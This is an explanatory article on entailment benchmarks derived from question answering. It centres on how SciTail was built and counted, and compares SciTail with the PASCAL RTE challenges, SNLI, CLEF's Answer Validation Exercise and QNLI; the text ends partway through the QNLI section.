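# Entailment benchmarks built from question answering, and what their scores measure

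## What is an entailment benchmark, and what changes when it starts from questions?

An entailment benchmark is a collection of text pairs for testing whether a computer program can tell when one text, the premise, supports another, the hypothesis. The program takes the premise as given. For example, the premise "Anna sold her bicycle to a neighbour" supports the hypothesis "Anna's neighbour bought a bicycle". Researchers call the task recognising textual entailment or natural language inference, and mostly use the two names interchangeably.

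The task became a shared test in 2005, when the European research network PASCAL ran its first challenge. The organisers, Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, argued in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005) that a common task would make it possible to compare methods for recognising the same meaning in different wordings. Question answering, summarisation and several other applications all need such methods, but each field was building and testing its own. One of the organisers' examples starts from the question "What does Peugeot manufacture?" A program finds a sentence about a politician's visit to Peugeot's newly renovated car factory. It can answer "cars" if it recognises that the sentence supports "Peugeot manufactures cars".

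### The typical reader

The usual definition of entailment is informal. NIST's *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011) defines a premise as entailing a hypothesis if a human reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The definition assumes that the reader has an ordinary command of the language and ordinary background knowledge.

Logical entailment is a different relation, which holds only if it is impossible for the premise to be true and the hypothesis false. *Defining Textual Entailment* (Korman, Mack and colleagues, 2018) gives examples of how the two relations differ. "There are Algerians in Paris" supports "There are Algerians in France" for any reader who knows some geography, but does not logically entail it, because logic alone does not establish that Paris is in France. A reader told that most passengers survived a crash will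 infer that some died, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived. Logical entailment can also hold when the premise is of no use to a reader. The axioms of set theory logically entail that every whole number above 1 has a unique factorisation into primes, but a list of axioms would not help someone who asked a search engine about prime factors.

Korman and colleagues argue that the typical-reader definition is too broad. Someone who reads that John entered a million-ticket raffle will infer that he most likely lost, but in their view the text does not entail that he lost. They propose that a premise entails a hypothesis when a typical reader would be *justified in inferring* the hypothesis itself, not merely that it is probable. The difference matters for question answering because a system that answered that John lost based only on the number of tickets would be guessing.

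*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) raises the more basic objection that the standard gives no normative basis for deciding whether an inference is correct. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) adds that annotators often disagree about a pair, while most research assumes that each pair has one true label. These are serious problems for a test of reasoning. They seem less damaging for question answering, where the person who wants the answer is also an ordinary reader, but they still mean that some of a model's "errors" will be readings that a minority of people share.

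### Two labels or three

The 2005 challenge had two labels, true and false, and "false" covered both hypotheses that the premise contradicts and hypotheses that it merely fails to support. A three-label scheme separates these cases into contradiction and neutral. The scheme goes back at least to a 1996 test suite called FraCaS, according to *Reverse-engineering NLI* (Blanck, Noble and Chatzikyriakidis, 2026). *Survey of NLU Benchmarks Diagnosing Linguistic Phenomena* (2025) dates the scheme's arrival in the PASCAL series to 2008. The informal wording is still used in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs* (2026), where the instructions to a language-model judge define entailment as "most likely true" given the premise, contradiction as "most likely false", and neutral as neither.

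The neutral label covers every pair that is neither entailment nor contradiction. *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) finds that these include pairs on unrelated topics, pairs whose hypothesis adds detail that the premise lacks, and pairs where the way language is used, rather than its literal meaning, blocks the inference. People also agree less on neutral than on the other two labels.

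Three labels are harder to pin down in logic than they look. Write *a* for the premise and *b* for the hypothesis, and suppose that entailment is the ordinary "if" of propositional logic, a → b, and contradiction is a → ¬b. A neutral pair would then need both formulas to be false. But a → b is false only when *a* is true and *b* is false, and a → ¬b is false only when both are true, so no pair could ever be neutral. Blanck and colleagues therefore read the labels as statements about all possible situations:

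- Entailment, □(a → b): *b* holds in every possible situation where *a* holds.
- Contradiction, □(a → ¬b): *b* fails in every possible situation where *a* holds.
- Neutral, ◇(a ∧ b) ∧ ◇(a ∧ ¬b): some possible situation has *a* with *b*, and some other has *a* without *b*.

Blanck and colleagues also consider a version in which entailment and contradiction require *a* to be possible, since each premise in the dataset they studied is the caption of a real photograph. The predictions of a model trained mainly on that dataset fitted this version somewhat better, though the researchers say they could not fully separate the two versions.

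### Hypotheses written to order

That dataset is SNLI, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) built it with about 2,500 online workers and described it in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. Each worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". The original caption became the premise, each new caption became a hypothesis, and the label recorded which of the three kinds of caption the worker had been asked for. These are elicited pairs, meaning that a person wrote each hypothesis after seeing both the premise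 and the wanted label.

The procedure is cheap enough to produce 570,152 pairs, and it yields the three labels in equal numbers. Bowman and colleagues had four more people label about a tenth of the pairs, and kept a label when at least three of the five judgments, including the original writer's, agreed. At least three agreed on 98% of these pairs, and all five agreed on 58%. Agreement beyond chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral.

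"A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. Bowman and colleagues settled such cases by having both sentences describe the scene in one photo, which is reasonable for captions but much less so for sentences that a search engine has brought together. *On Reference (In-)Determinacy in Natural Language Inference* (Chen, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this assumption on 1,143 pairs of a claim and a retrieved Wikipedia sentence, 905 of them neutral. A model trained on SNLI alone recognised only 22% of the neutral pairs as neutral. The test was hard because Chen and colleagues drew the pairs from cases where another model had already predicted entailment or contradiction, but the errors were in the direction one would expect from the same-scene assumption.

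*A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced MultiNLI, a set of 433,000 pairs. It extended the SNLI procedure to ten genres of written and spoken English, from fiction to telephone calls.

### Hypotheses taken from questions

The other route starts from a question that already has an answer. Take "Which gas do plants absorb to make sugar?" with the answer "carbon dioxide". Question and answer together give the hypothesis "Plants absorb carbon dioxide to make sugar". A search through existing text might then return these two sentences:

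- "Leaves draw in carbon dioxide and, with energy from sunlight, turn it into glucose."
- "Burning dead plants releases carbon dioxide into the air."

A reader would infer the hypothesis from the sentence about leaves, so that pair is an entailment. The sentence about burning shares the words "plants" and "carbon dioxide" with the hypothesis but doesn't support it, so that pair is neutral.

Annotators for the 2005 challenge made some of their pairs in a similar way, by hand. The main example of this method is SciTail, which Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2018) built from school science questions and sentences retrieved from the web. More recently, Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, had a language model merge Hebrew questions with their answers, and used the passage that came with each question as the premise.

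Starting from questions changes the order of work. In SNLI, a worker was given a label and wrote a sentence to fit it. For SciTail, people judged how two texts were related after the texts had been paired, so nothing guaranteed equal numbers of each label. Contradictions were rare in a pilot round, and Khot and colleagues dropped that label, leaving entailment and neutral. This loses little for question answering, since neither a sentence that contradicts an answer nor a sentence on another topic supports it. The same-scene problem probably shrinks too, because science questions mostly yield general statements about plants or gases rather than reports about one particular boat.

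"Independent" has two largely unrelated meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse. Khot and colleagues criticise earlier datasets because their makers built them independently of any end task, meaning the application that entailment is supposed to serve. They recommend SciTail because the people who wrote its premises worked independently of those who wrote its hypotheses.

SNLI is independent of any end task, but its hypotheses depend heavily on its premises because workers wrote each one with the premise in view. SciTail pairs exam questions, which Khot and colleagues reworded as statements, with sentences from web pages. The original writers of the questions and the web pages worked independently of each other and without entailment in mind. However, a web sentence entered the dataset only if a search for the words of a question and its answer returned it, so the choice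 of pairs depends on the end task of question answering and on shared vocabulary. Chen and colleagues mistakenly list SciTail among datasets whose makers wrote hypotheses for given premises.

### Scores, baselines and splits

The usual score on an entailment benchmark is accuracy, the share of pairs to which a model gives the right label. It means little without the majority baseline, which is the accuracy from always giving the most frequent label. Williams and colleagues put this baseline at 34.3% for SNLI, where the labels are nearly even. Merging contradiction and neutral into one label raises the SNLI baseline to 66%, as Bowman and colleagues note, without changing the texts. In the caption dataset of *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017), the baseline is 41.6%, the share of items that are contradictions. In SciTail's test set, 1,284 of the 2,126 pairs are neutral,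 so the baseline is about 60%.

A rough correction is to ask how much of the distance between the baseline and a perfect score a model has covered:

(accuracy − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

An accuracy of 75% covers about 62% of that distance on SNLI and about 37% on SciTail, a difference that comparing raw accuracies would hide.

Baselines also differ between parts of the same dataset, and published ones can be wrong. Khot and colleagues report a majority baseline of 63.3% for SciTail's development set, but their counts for that set, 657 entailments and 647 neutral pairs, give 50.4%. The reported figure is close to the share of neutral pairs in the training set. The majority baseline can also be too low a standard. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018), models that never received the premise clearly beat it on six of ten datasets by exploiting artifacts, which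 are patterns that reveal the label because of how the dataset was made.

Benchmark makers divide their pairs into three parts: a training set that the model learns from, a development set for comparing versions and settings, and a test set reserved for the final score. Related pairs have to stay in the same part, or a model could benefit from having already seen half of a test pair. In SNLI, pairs share captions, which usually have three hypotheses each, so Bowman and colleagues kept each caption within one part. In SciTail, pairs share hypotheses, which have about 15 premises each on average, and Khot and colleagues divided the data by question. They followed the existing division of the question sets so that a system trained on the pairs could still be tested on the original test questions. As a result, the 2,126 test pairs come from only 171 questions. A model that handles one hypothesis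 incorrectly may get a whole batch of pairs wrong, so the test set has fewer independent examples than the number of pairs suggests.

### What Khot and colleagues claimed for SciTail

Khot and colleagues said that pairs of this kind are harder than those of earlier benchmarks, and pointed to models that did well on SNLI but stayed close to the majority baseline on SciTail. They gave several reasons: the two sentences in each pair have separate authors, web sentences are messy and varied, and retrieval produces high word overlap even in neutral pairs. Any of these alone could make a dataset hard, so a low score does not by itself show that separate authorship is responsible.

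Khot and colleagues also said that a substantial gain on SciTail is "expected to translate into better QA performance". The argument is that a question-answering system must both find relevant text and judge whether it supports an answer, and SciTail tests only the judging. A system could turn each answer choice into a hypothesis, score it against a retrieved sentence and return the choice with the highest score, so a better judge should pick better answers. This is plausible, but the organisers of the 2005 challenge, who had also drawn their pairs from applications, warned that results on those pairs do not directly predict performance in any particular application. Khot and colleagues did not test in their paper whether gains on SciTail improve question answering, and they left that to future work.

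## How was SciTail built, step by step?

Khot and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a question from a fourth-grade science test, for children aged about nine or ten. The children must pick the answer that "best explains how stems transport water to other parts of the plant". The correct answer is "through a system of tubes", and the three wrong ones involve chlorophyll, photosynthesis and turning water into food.

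### Where the questions came from

Khot and colleagues started with 3,234 multiple-choice questions. Of these, 2,835 came from SciQ, a collection of 13,679 science questions that online workers wrote for pay. The other 399 came from exams, 204 from fourth grade and 195 from eighth grade.

To make SciQ, Welbl, Liu and Gardner (2017, *Crowdsourcing Multiple Choice Science Questions*) took paragraphs from 28 science textbooks, removed unsuitable ones with a set of rules, and showed each worker three. The worker chose one and wrote a question that the paragraph answered. The instructions were to ask about general principles rather than very specific facts, and to keep answers to at most three words. A second worker then judged whether the question could appear in a school exam and supplied three wrong answers, with help from a model trained on real exam questions.

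SciQ questions look a lot like real exam questions. Welbl and colleagues paired 100 SciQ questions with 100 real ones and asked people to pick the real question in each pair. People were right 55% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing, although a test of this size could easily miss a modest difference.

The worker who wrote a SciQ question never saw the web sentence that later became a premise, so the two texts in a SciTail pair have independent authors in the sense that Khot and colleagues intended. But the worker did see a textbook paragraph and could borrow its wording. In one SciQ item about global winds, the question and its paragraph share the phrase "northeast to southwest or the reverse in the northern hemisphere". Welbl and colleagues found their textbooks on free websites such as CK-12 and OpenStax, and Khot and colleagues took most of their premises from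 a web crawl. If the crawl included any of those pages, or copies of them, some hypotheses may have been paired with the sentences that inspired them. Neither team reports checking for this.

### From a question to a statement

A premise can support a statement but not a question, so Khot and colleagues rewrote each question by hand as a sentence with a blank, choosing the wording that best suited its answer choices. The example becomes "Stems transport water to other parts of the plant ____". Filling the blank with the correct answer gives the hypothesis:

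*Stems transport water to other parts of the plant through a system of tubes.*

To answer the exam's "best explains" question, a pupil has to compare four explanations. The finished pair contains just one of them, so a model only has to decide whether a given sentence supports it.

Putting the answer into the blank usually gives normal English, but not always. One SciTail hypothesis is "Precipitation commonly occur(s) along a cold front". Another is "Earth rotates on its axis once times in one day", where the answer "once" has evidently gone into a blank meant for a number. This second example appears in Hugging Face's *nli mix*, a public collection of entailment data that includes SciTail.

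Writing the hypotheses by hand was practical because each question needs only one, however many premises it has. Having one hypothesis per question also makes the hypotheses much less varied than the premises. Khot and colleagues counted 4,010 distinct words in the hypotheses and 23,968 in the premises.

### Searching for premises

Khot and colleagues searched 280 gigabytes of plain text from web pages, along with 80,000 sentences from sources chosen for their subject matter. *Leveraging Term Banks for Answering Complex Questions* (2017) describes a web crawl of the same size, quite possibly the same one, that contained 1.75 billion English sentences.

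The query contained the words of the question and its correct answer, except very common words such as "the" and "of". For the plant question, it would include "stems", "transport", "water", "plant", "system" and "tubes". Khot, Sabharwal and Clark (2017), in *Answering Complex Questions Using Open Information Extraction*, had already used this kind of query in a question-answering system. They ran it in Elasticsearch, a search engine that normally ranks texts by how many of the query's words they contain and gives rare words more weight.

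SciTail kept the top 40 sentences for each question. One of the sentences for the plant question says that water and other materials in trees travel "throughout the stem and branches in thin, hollow tubes". Another is an instruction, apparently from a classroom experiment, to cut plant stems and insert them into tubing under water. Both mention stems, water and tubes or tubing, so a search that matches words has little basis for ranking one above the other, but only the sentence about trees supports the hypothesis.

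SciTail retrieves sentences with a search query, so it gets neutral pairs that look like entailments without anyone having to write a misleading sentence. Including the answer in the query makes these pairs more misleading, because a retrieved sentence will often contain the answer even when it has nothing to do with the question.

In their 2017 system, Khot, Sabharwal and Clark ignored sentences longer than 300 characters and sentences with words like "not" and "except" when they extracted facts for a new question, because such sentences tended to cause bad inferences. They seem not to have applied the negation filter to SciTail, where one premise begins "If the conditions are not cold enough". They describe the web sentences as unfiltered, and one premise in *nli mix* has a name and a long row of equals signs before "Once per day, the earth rotates about its axis". When they ran a parser,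 a program that analyses grammatical structure, it found a full sentence in 99.1% of the hypotheses but only 89.5% of the premises.

### Five judgments for every sentence

Khot and colleagues then hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers saw a question, its correct answer and a batch of ten retrieved sentences. They put each sentence into one of three categories, and five workers judged every sentence:

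- **Complete support:** the sentence fully supports the answer.
- **Partial support:** the sentence is related to the question but supports the answer only in part.
- **Unrelated:** the sentence is unrelated to the question.

The workers judged whether a text supported an answer to a question, and Khot and colleagues gave the resulting label to the statement they had made from that question and answer. This makes little difference if the statement is a good paraphrase, but a garbled statement can still have a sensible label.

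Sentences with complete support became entailments. In one example from Khot and colleagues, the hypothesis is "When waves of two different frequencies interfere, beating occurs". The premise defines beats as repeating fluctuations in the intensity of a sound, heard when two waves of very similar frequencies interfere. A reader has to connect "beating" with "beats" and ignore the rest of the definition. Strictly speaking, the hypothesis is more general than the premise, since two frequencies can be different without being similar. That difference wouldn't matter to someone looking for an answer to the exam question, and a definition of entailment based on typical readers allows for it.

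Unrelated sentences became neutral premises. Another hypothesis states that, because trees add water vapour to the air, "cutting down forests leads to longer periods of drought". Its premise is "During periods of drought, trees died and prairie plants took over previously forested regions". Both mention forests and drought, but the premise describes drought destroying forests, not the loss of forests prolonging drought. "Unrelated" is a reasonable label if it means that the premise doesn't help to answer the exam question, though it is a slightly odd description of two sentences on related topics.

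Khot and colleagues left out sentences that only partly supported the hypothesis. For example, one hypothesis is that plasma makes up the sun and other stars, as well as lightning and the northern lights. The premise "Our Sun and other stars are in the plasma state" supports only the part about the sun and other stars. The usual three-label scheme would label this pair neutral, so SciTail's neutral label is narrower than the usual one. Khot and colleagues wanted to capture the obvious reasoning that any layperson can do, and suggested that the partial cases might be useful later for finding gaps in a system's knowledge.

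### Why only correct answers, and why four votes out of five

Each question also had wrong answers, and Khot and colleagues could have turned those into hypotheses too, such as "Stems transport water to other parts of the plant by converting water to food". They assumed that retrieved sentences would not support a wrong answer, so that paying people to confirm it would be a waste. They checked the assumption by hand on sentences retrieved for wrong answers:

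- 88% gave the wrong answer no support.
- 4% gave it only partial support.
- 8% either contradicted the statement or belonged to a question that was itself faulty.

Khot and colleagues do not give the number of sentences in this check, but the result is about what one would expect. They could not assume a label for sentences retrieved for correct answers, since some support the answer and most do not, so human judgment was worth paying for there. Using these correct answers also means that nearly every hypothesis in SciTail is a true statement about science, whichever label the pair has.

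Using only correct answers probably also explains why the pilot round produced so few contradictions. To contradict the plant hypothesis, a web sentence would have to deny that stems carry water through tubes, and people seldom write sentences that deny what school textbooks teach. If the dataset had included wrong answers, the contradiction label might have been worth keeping.

In the last filtering step, Khot and colleagues kept a sentence only if at least four of five workers (80%) gave it the same judgment, because some sentences can be read in more than one way. SNLI required only three matching judgments out of five. SciTail's rule drops a sentence that three workers marked as complete support and two as partial support, even though all five considered it relevant.

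Researchers who want to apply a different rule can use the workers' original votes. The Allen Institute for AI's download page, *SciTail Dataset* (2017), offers a file that lists how many workers chose each category for every sentence, along with the sentence's position in the search results. Researchers could use this file to rebuild SciTail with the partial cases included, or to check whether sentences near the top of the results are more likely to be entailments.

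### From 115,564 sentences to 27,026 pairs

The filters removed more than three-quarters of the sentences the workers had judged. Khot and colleagues give most of the counts below, and the row for rejected questions was calculated by subtraction.

| Stage | Questions | Sentences |
|---|---:|---:|
| Judged by workers | 3,234 | 115,564 |
| Rejected because no sentence supported the answer | 1,400 | 54,746 |
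| Remaining | 1,834 | 60,818 |
| Set aside as ambiguous or partial | – | 33,792 |
| **In the dataset** | **1,834** | **27,026** |
| of which entailments | | 10,101 |
| of which neutral | | 16,925 |

Forty sentences for each of the 3,234 questions would have made 129,360, so about a tenth are missing before filtering. Khot and colleagues don't explain the shortfall. Duplicate sentences, which are common on the web, are one possible reason.

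The rejected questions are 43.3% of the total. Khot and colleagues suggest that answering these questions requires combining several sentences, or that a better search would have found a single suitable one. SciQ questions survived more often than exam questions: 1,649 of 2,835 (58%), against 102 of 204 from fourth-grade exams (50%) and 83 of 195 from eighth-grade exams (43%). This makes sense because each SciQ question was written from a single paragraph that answered it, while exam writers had no such constraint. SciQ supplies about 90% of the questions in the finished dataset.

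For the questions that remained, Khot and colleagues report that only 16.6% of retrieved sentences gave enough support. The counts confirm this:

10,101 / (10,101 + 16,925 + 33,792) = 10,101 / 60,818 ≈ 16.6%

In the same passage they describe these as "the 43% of questions that were answerable by a single sentence", which must be a slip, because 56.7% of the questions were answerable that way and the other 43% were not.

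Entailments made up 8.7% of all the sentences that workers judged, 16.6% of the sentences for the remaining questions, and 37.4% of the pairs in the finished dataset. SciTail therefore has a much higher proportion of supporting sentences than the searches returned.

### The three parts and their labels

The proportions of the two labels differ a good deal between the training, development and test sets.

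| Part | Questions | Pairs | Entailments | Neutral | Share neutral |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Training | 1,542 | 23,596 | 8,602 | 14,994 | 63.5% |
| Development | 121 | 1,304 | 657 | 647 | 49.6% |
| Test | 171 | 2,126 | 842 | 1,284 | 60.4% |

The difference comes mainly from the neutral pairs. The average number of entailments per question is similar across the sets, at about 5.6 in training, 5.4 in development and 4.9 in test. The average number of neutral pairs per question is 9.7 in training but only 5.3 in development. Khot and colleagues give no reason for this. Because the development set has just 121 questions, a group of questions that happened to have few clearly unrelated sentences could lower its average considerably.

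These counts conflict with the published development baseline of 63.3%, but they look more reliable because the three parts add up exactly to the totals for questions, pairs and both labels. A simple word-overlap model scored 65.0% on the development set, which looks almost worthless next to 63.3% but is nearly 15 points above the baseline calculated from the counts.

*How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026), a study of how language models handle entailment when given a few worked examples, also puts the neutral share of SciTail at 63.3%. The share calculated from the published counts is 62.6% for the whole dataset and 60.4% for the test set, which the study used to evaluate its models.

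### Why some copies are 499 pairs short

A SciTail download may contain 23,097 training pairs instead of 23,596. TensorFlow's *sci_tail*, for example, lists the smaller number, although its description still gives a total of 27,026 pairs. The difference may come from the file format, since Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for "scitail"* gives separate counts for the four formats in which the Allen Institute for AI released the data. Two of these formats include a graph of the grammatical relations in each hypothesis, which Khot and colleagues' model needs as input.

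| Training pairs | JSON files | Tab-separated files | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without the graph | 23,596 | 23,097 | 499 |
| With the graph | 23,587 | 23,088 | 499 |

The nine pairs missing from both formats with the graph are probably missing because the software could not produce a graph for them. The gap of exactly 499 pairs between the JSON and tab-separated files is more likely to come from an error in reading the tab-separated files than from someone deliberately removing bad pairs, since there is no obvious reason to remove them from both tab-separated versions and neither JSON version.

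Hugging Face's loading code supports the same conclusion. It reads the JSON files one line at a time, so each line gives one pair. It reads the tab-separated files with Python's standard table reader on the default settings, which treat a quotation mark at the start of a field as the opening of a quoted passage. Everything up to the next quotation mark then becomes part of that field, including tabs and line breaks. Web premises are likely to cause trouble here, because splitting a long quotation into sentences leaves an opening mark without a closing one. The table reader would then merge that premise and the pairs on the following lines into one long, garbled pair.

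A second loading program on Hugging Face (2022) avoids the problem by turning off the special treatment of quotation marks in the same tab-separated files. Its programmer explained in a comment that the examples can contain quotation marks in the middle of the text.

The development and test sets fit this explanation less well. They have 1,304 and 2,126 pairs in every format, so none of their 3,430 pairs went missing. A few stray quotation marks can absorb hundreds of lines, and by chance they may all have fallen in the training set. Or the tab-separated training files may actually be shorter. Counting the lines in one of them would show which is true.

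The missing pairs are only 2% of the training data, and every copy has the same number of test pairs, so the effect on published test scores is probably small. But the short copies might explain the 63.3% figure. The full training set is 63.5% neutral, and that share would fall to 63.3% in the shortened set if about 374 of the 499 missing pairs are neutral. This is a guess, but the same files could be used to check it.

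## How else has question answering been turned into entailment data?

In 2005, more than a decade before SciTail, the first PASCAL challenge included some entailment pairs made from questions and answers. Later projects changed who writes the statement, where the premise comes from and who supplies the label.

### The PASCAL challenges

Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006), in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, describe how annotators drew pairs from seven settings, each imitating an application such as machine translation, information retrieval or question answering. For the question-answering pairs, annotators took questions, mostly from existing competitions, and ran them through TextMap, an online question-answering system. They picked a snippet that the system returned and reworded the question as a statement containing the answer. For "Who is Ariel Sharon?", one snippet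 was "Israel's Prime Minister, Ariel Sharon, visited Prague", and the hypothesis was "Ariel Sharon is Israel's Prime Minister".

The method is close to SciTail's, but the annotators had much more influence over which pairs were included. They aimed for equal numbers of true and false pairs and limited the share of difficult ones. They also replaced pronouns with names and often shortened the hypotheses. A second annotator then judged each pair without seeing where it came from. The two agreed on about 80% of the pairs, and the organisers discarded the rest. One organiser removed a further 13% of the original pairs because they might seem controversial, which left 1,367 pairs across all seven settings.

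The organisers had told the annotators to avoid a strong link between entailment and shared words. The annotators seem to have overcorrected, since false pairs outnumbered true ones among pairs with very high word overlap. Even so, a simple program that used only word overlap reached 58% accuracy, when the competing systems scored between 50% and 60%.

Dagan and colleagues suggested that future datasets should have more natural mixtures of pairs. Their ideas included collecting the inputs and outputs of working systems, and gathering several candidate texts for a single hypothesis, as a system does when it ranks search results. SciTail, with about 15 premises for each hypothesis, follows the second idea fairly closely.

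The PASCAL organisers took up the first idea almost at once. *The second pascal recognising textual entailment challenge* (Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues) based most of its pairs on the outputs of actual systems. A year later, *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) used passages that question-answering systems had found on the web. An annotator picked a term of the right type from the passage, whether or not it was the correct answer, and put it into the reworded question. For example, a passage about an expedition with a permit to climb "8848m. high Mt. Everest" was paired with the hypothesis "Mount Everest is 8848m high".

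The passages in this third challenge were rougher than those in the first, because annotators corrected some spelling and punctuation but made no major changes. Annotators still disagreed about many pairs. Giampiccolo and colleagues removed 19.2% of the test pairs because three annotators did not all agree, and then 9.4% of what remained. Annotators usually disagreed when the hypothesis was more specific than the text, or stated as fact something that the text presented as one person's opinion. The finished set had 200 question-answering pairs for development and 200 for testing, far too few to train the neural models that came later.

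### The Answer Validation Exercise

The Cross-Language Evaluation Forum (CLEF) organised contests for question-answering systems in several European languages, and human assessors judged the systems' answers. In 2006 it added the *Answer Validation Exercise*, a contest for programs that could make the same judgments. According to its call for participation, the organisers would turn a question and a system's answer into a statement, and a program would decide whether the text that came with the answer entailed that statement. If it did, the answer was expected to be correct.

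*Answer Validation Exercise*, the organisers' page at UNED, Spain's national distance-learning university, describes how they made the statements for CLEF. A person wrote one pattern for each question, so "What is Atlantis" became "Atlantis is ____", and software filled the blank with each answer a system had produced, right or wrong. SciTail's fill-in-the-blank statements work the same way but contain only correct answers. A CLEF pair could therefore be false because the answer was wrong or because the text gave too little evidence for a correct answer. In SciTail, pairs are false only for the second reason.

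The labels took little extra work because assessors had already judged the answers for the main contest. UNED used their Spanish judgments from 2003 to 2005 to build a training set, SPARTE, with 2,804 pairs from 635 questions, of which 676 pairs (24%) were true. The organisers kept this imbalance because it reflected what real systems had submitted.

A program that calls every SPARTE pair false is right 76% of the time and never finds a correct answer. The organisers therefore proposed scoring programs on how well they detected true pairs, using precision (the share of pairs marked true that really are true) and recall (the share of true pairs that the program finds). The F-measure combines the two:

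F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A program that labels every pair true has a precision of 24%, a recall of 100% and an F-measure of about 0.39, so a useful program would need a higher F-measure than that. Labeling every pair false earns no credit, because it finds no true pairs.

The 2008 edition was closer to the end task of question answering. Participants received the question, the answer and the text separately, with all the answers to a question grouped together. Their programs had to validate or reject each answer and select at most one of the validated answers. The organisers could then compare the selected answers with those of the original question-answering systems and estimate how much a validator might improve those systems. In this respect the exercise was a more complete test than SciTail, which came with no such measurement.

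### RTE-6 and SciTail's claims to be first

RTE-6, the sixth challenge in the series that PASCAL began, drew on summarisation. In *The Sixth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues replaced the usual list of separate pairs with a search for entailments in a real collection of news. The task was set in update summarisation, where a system summarises new articles for someone who has already read the earlier ones. A sentence that the earlier articles entail adds nothing to such a summary. According to Khot and colleagues, the hypotheses came from the outputs of the previous year's summarisation task, and the premises were sentences retrieved from the news collection.

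Peter Clark worked on both RTE-6 and SciTail, so the SciTail team knew this precedent well. In a footnote, they list RTE-6 as one of a few small datasets derived from an end task, "with fewer than 1000 examples". That number is misleading, because they themselves describe the RTE-6 development set as having 16,000 pairs, of which 897 are entailments, so "examples" can only mean entailments.

Khot and colleagues make three claims of priority or size for SciTail, and they hold up to different degrees:

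- **First from natural sentences alone.** This is too strong. The premises did exist on the web, but the hypotheses did not exist until the team reworded the questions. If a reworded question counts as natural, the Answer Validation Exercise has a similar claim, since nobody wrote its questions or its news articles to test entailment.
- **First from multiple-choice question answering.** This seems right. The PASCAL and CLEF questions were open-ended, with no fixed answer choices.
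- **Largest from an end task, with natural text on both sides.** This depends on what one counts. SciTail has 10,101 entailments, more than ten times as many as the RTE-6 development set. But the 16,000 pairs leave out the RTE-6 test set, and a test set of similar size would bring the total above SciTail's 27,026.

SciTail's advance was to combine three features found separately in earlier projects: many premises for each hypothesis, a new human judgment of every pair, and enough data to train a neural model.

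### Linguistic theory or the needs of applications?

The first PASCAL challenge also started an argument about what its labels should mean. One pair has a premise describing Yemen as "an Arab, Islamic and independent sovereign state" and the hypothesis "The national language of Yemen is Arabic", which the annotators marked true. Most readers would probably agree, but the premise does not mention language.

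Annie Zaenen, Lauri Karttunen and Richard Crouch objected to this looseness in *Local Textual Inference: Can it be Defined or Circumscribed?* (2005). They wanted dataset makers to distinguish several relations that linguists keep apart:

- **Entailment** in the strict sense. "Anna managed to repair her bicycle" entails that she repaired it.
- **Conventional implicature**, which comes from the meaning of particular words without being the main point of the sentence. "Even Anna was late" suggests that Anna is usually punctual.
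- **Conversational implicature**, which a listener draws by assuming that the speaker is being helpful. "Some of the pupils passed" suggests that some failed, but the speaker can add "in fact, all of them did".
- **World knowledge**, such as which language people speak in Arab countries.

In their view, the first three belong to understanding language, and a test of understanding should cover them systematically. But they hold that language-processing systems "cannot be held responsible for knowledge of what goes on in the world" (quoted in Poliak (2020), *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*). A system that fails on Yemen may not know the fact, and you couldn't tell that from a single true-or-false label.

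Christopher Manning replied in 2006 that the right standard is what an ordinary reader would conclude, because those are the conclusions applications need. A search engine's users do not care whether an inference rests on grammar, convention or geography. In an abstract for a talk at Stanford's *Broad Area Colloquium For AI-Geometry-Graphics-Robotics-Vision*, Manning described the task as drawing conclusions "as a human would", with whatever common-sense knowledge that takes. In his example, Romano Prodi meets George Bush to discuss abolishing farm subsidies in Europe and the US. A reader should conclude that the two men have met and that the US has farm subsidies. The text only presupposes the subsidies, but it would still answer a question about whether they exist.

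Zaenen and colleagues disagreed with Manning about the purpose of the data. They wanted a test that could show which ability a system lacked, while Manning wanted one that rewarded the inferences people actually use. Both sides disliked the word "entailment" for the broader relation, and Poliak says that "Recognizing Textual Inference" would have been a better name.

Dagan and colleagues sided with the applications but acknowledged a problem for both positions. Nobody has a clear way to separate knowledge of language from knowledge of the world, and what a reader may assume depends on the hypothesis. A reader may assume that Arabic is Yemen's national language when judging whether a person who grew up there speaks Arabic, but not when judging the original Yemen pair, because there the premise has to support that claim.

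SciTail follows Manning in relying on the judgment of laypeople. An error on a SciTail pair therefore does not show whether the model misread the sentence or lacked a scientific fact, a problem that Zaenen and colleagues predicted. Poliak, whose view is closer to theirs, recommends datasets that each test a specific feature of language.

### QNLI: leaving the question as it is

QNLI skips the step of turning a question into a statement. It is one of the tasks in GLUE, a collection that Wang, Singh and colleagues released in 2018 to compare general-purpose language models. QNLI's source is SQuAD, a set of questions that online workers wrote about Wikipedia paragraphs, with each answer marked as a stretch of text in the paragraph. Wang and colleagues paired each question with each sentence in its paragraph and dropped pairs with little word overlap. A pair counts as an entailment if the sentence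 contains the answer.

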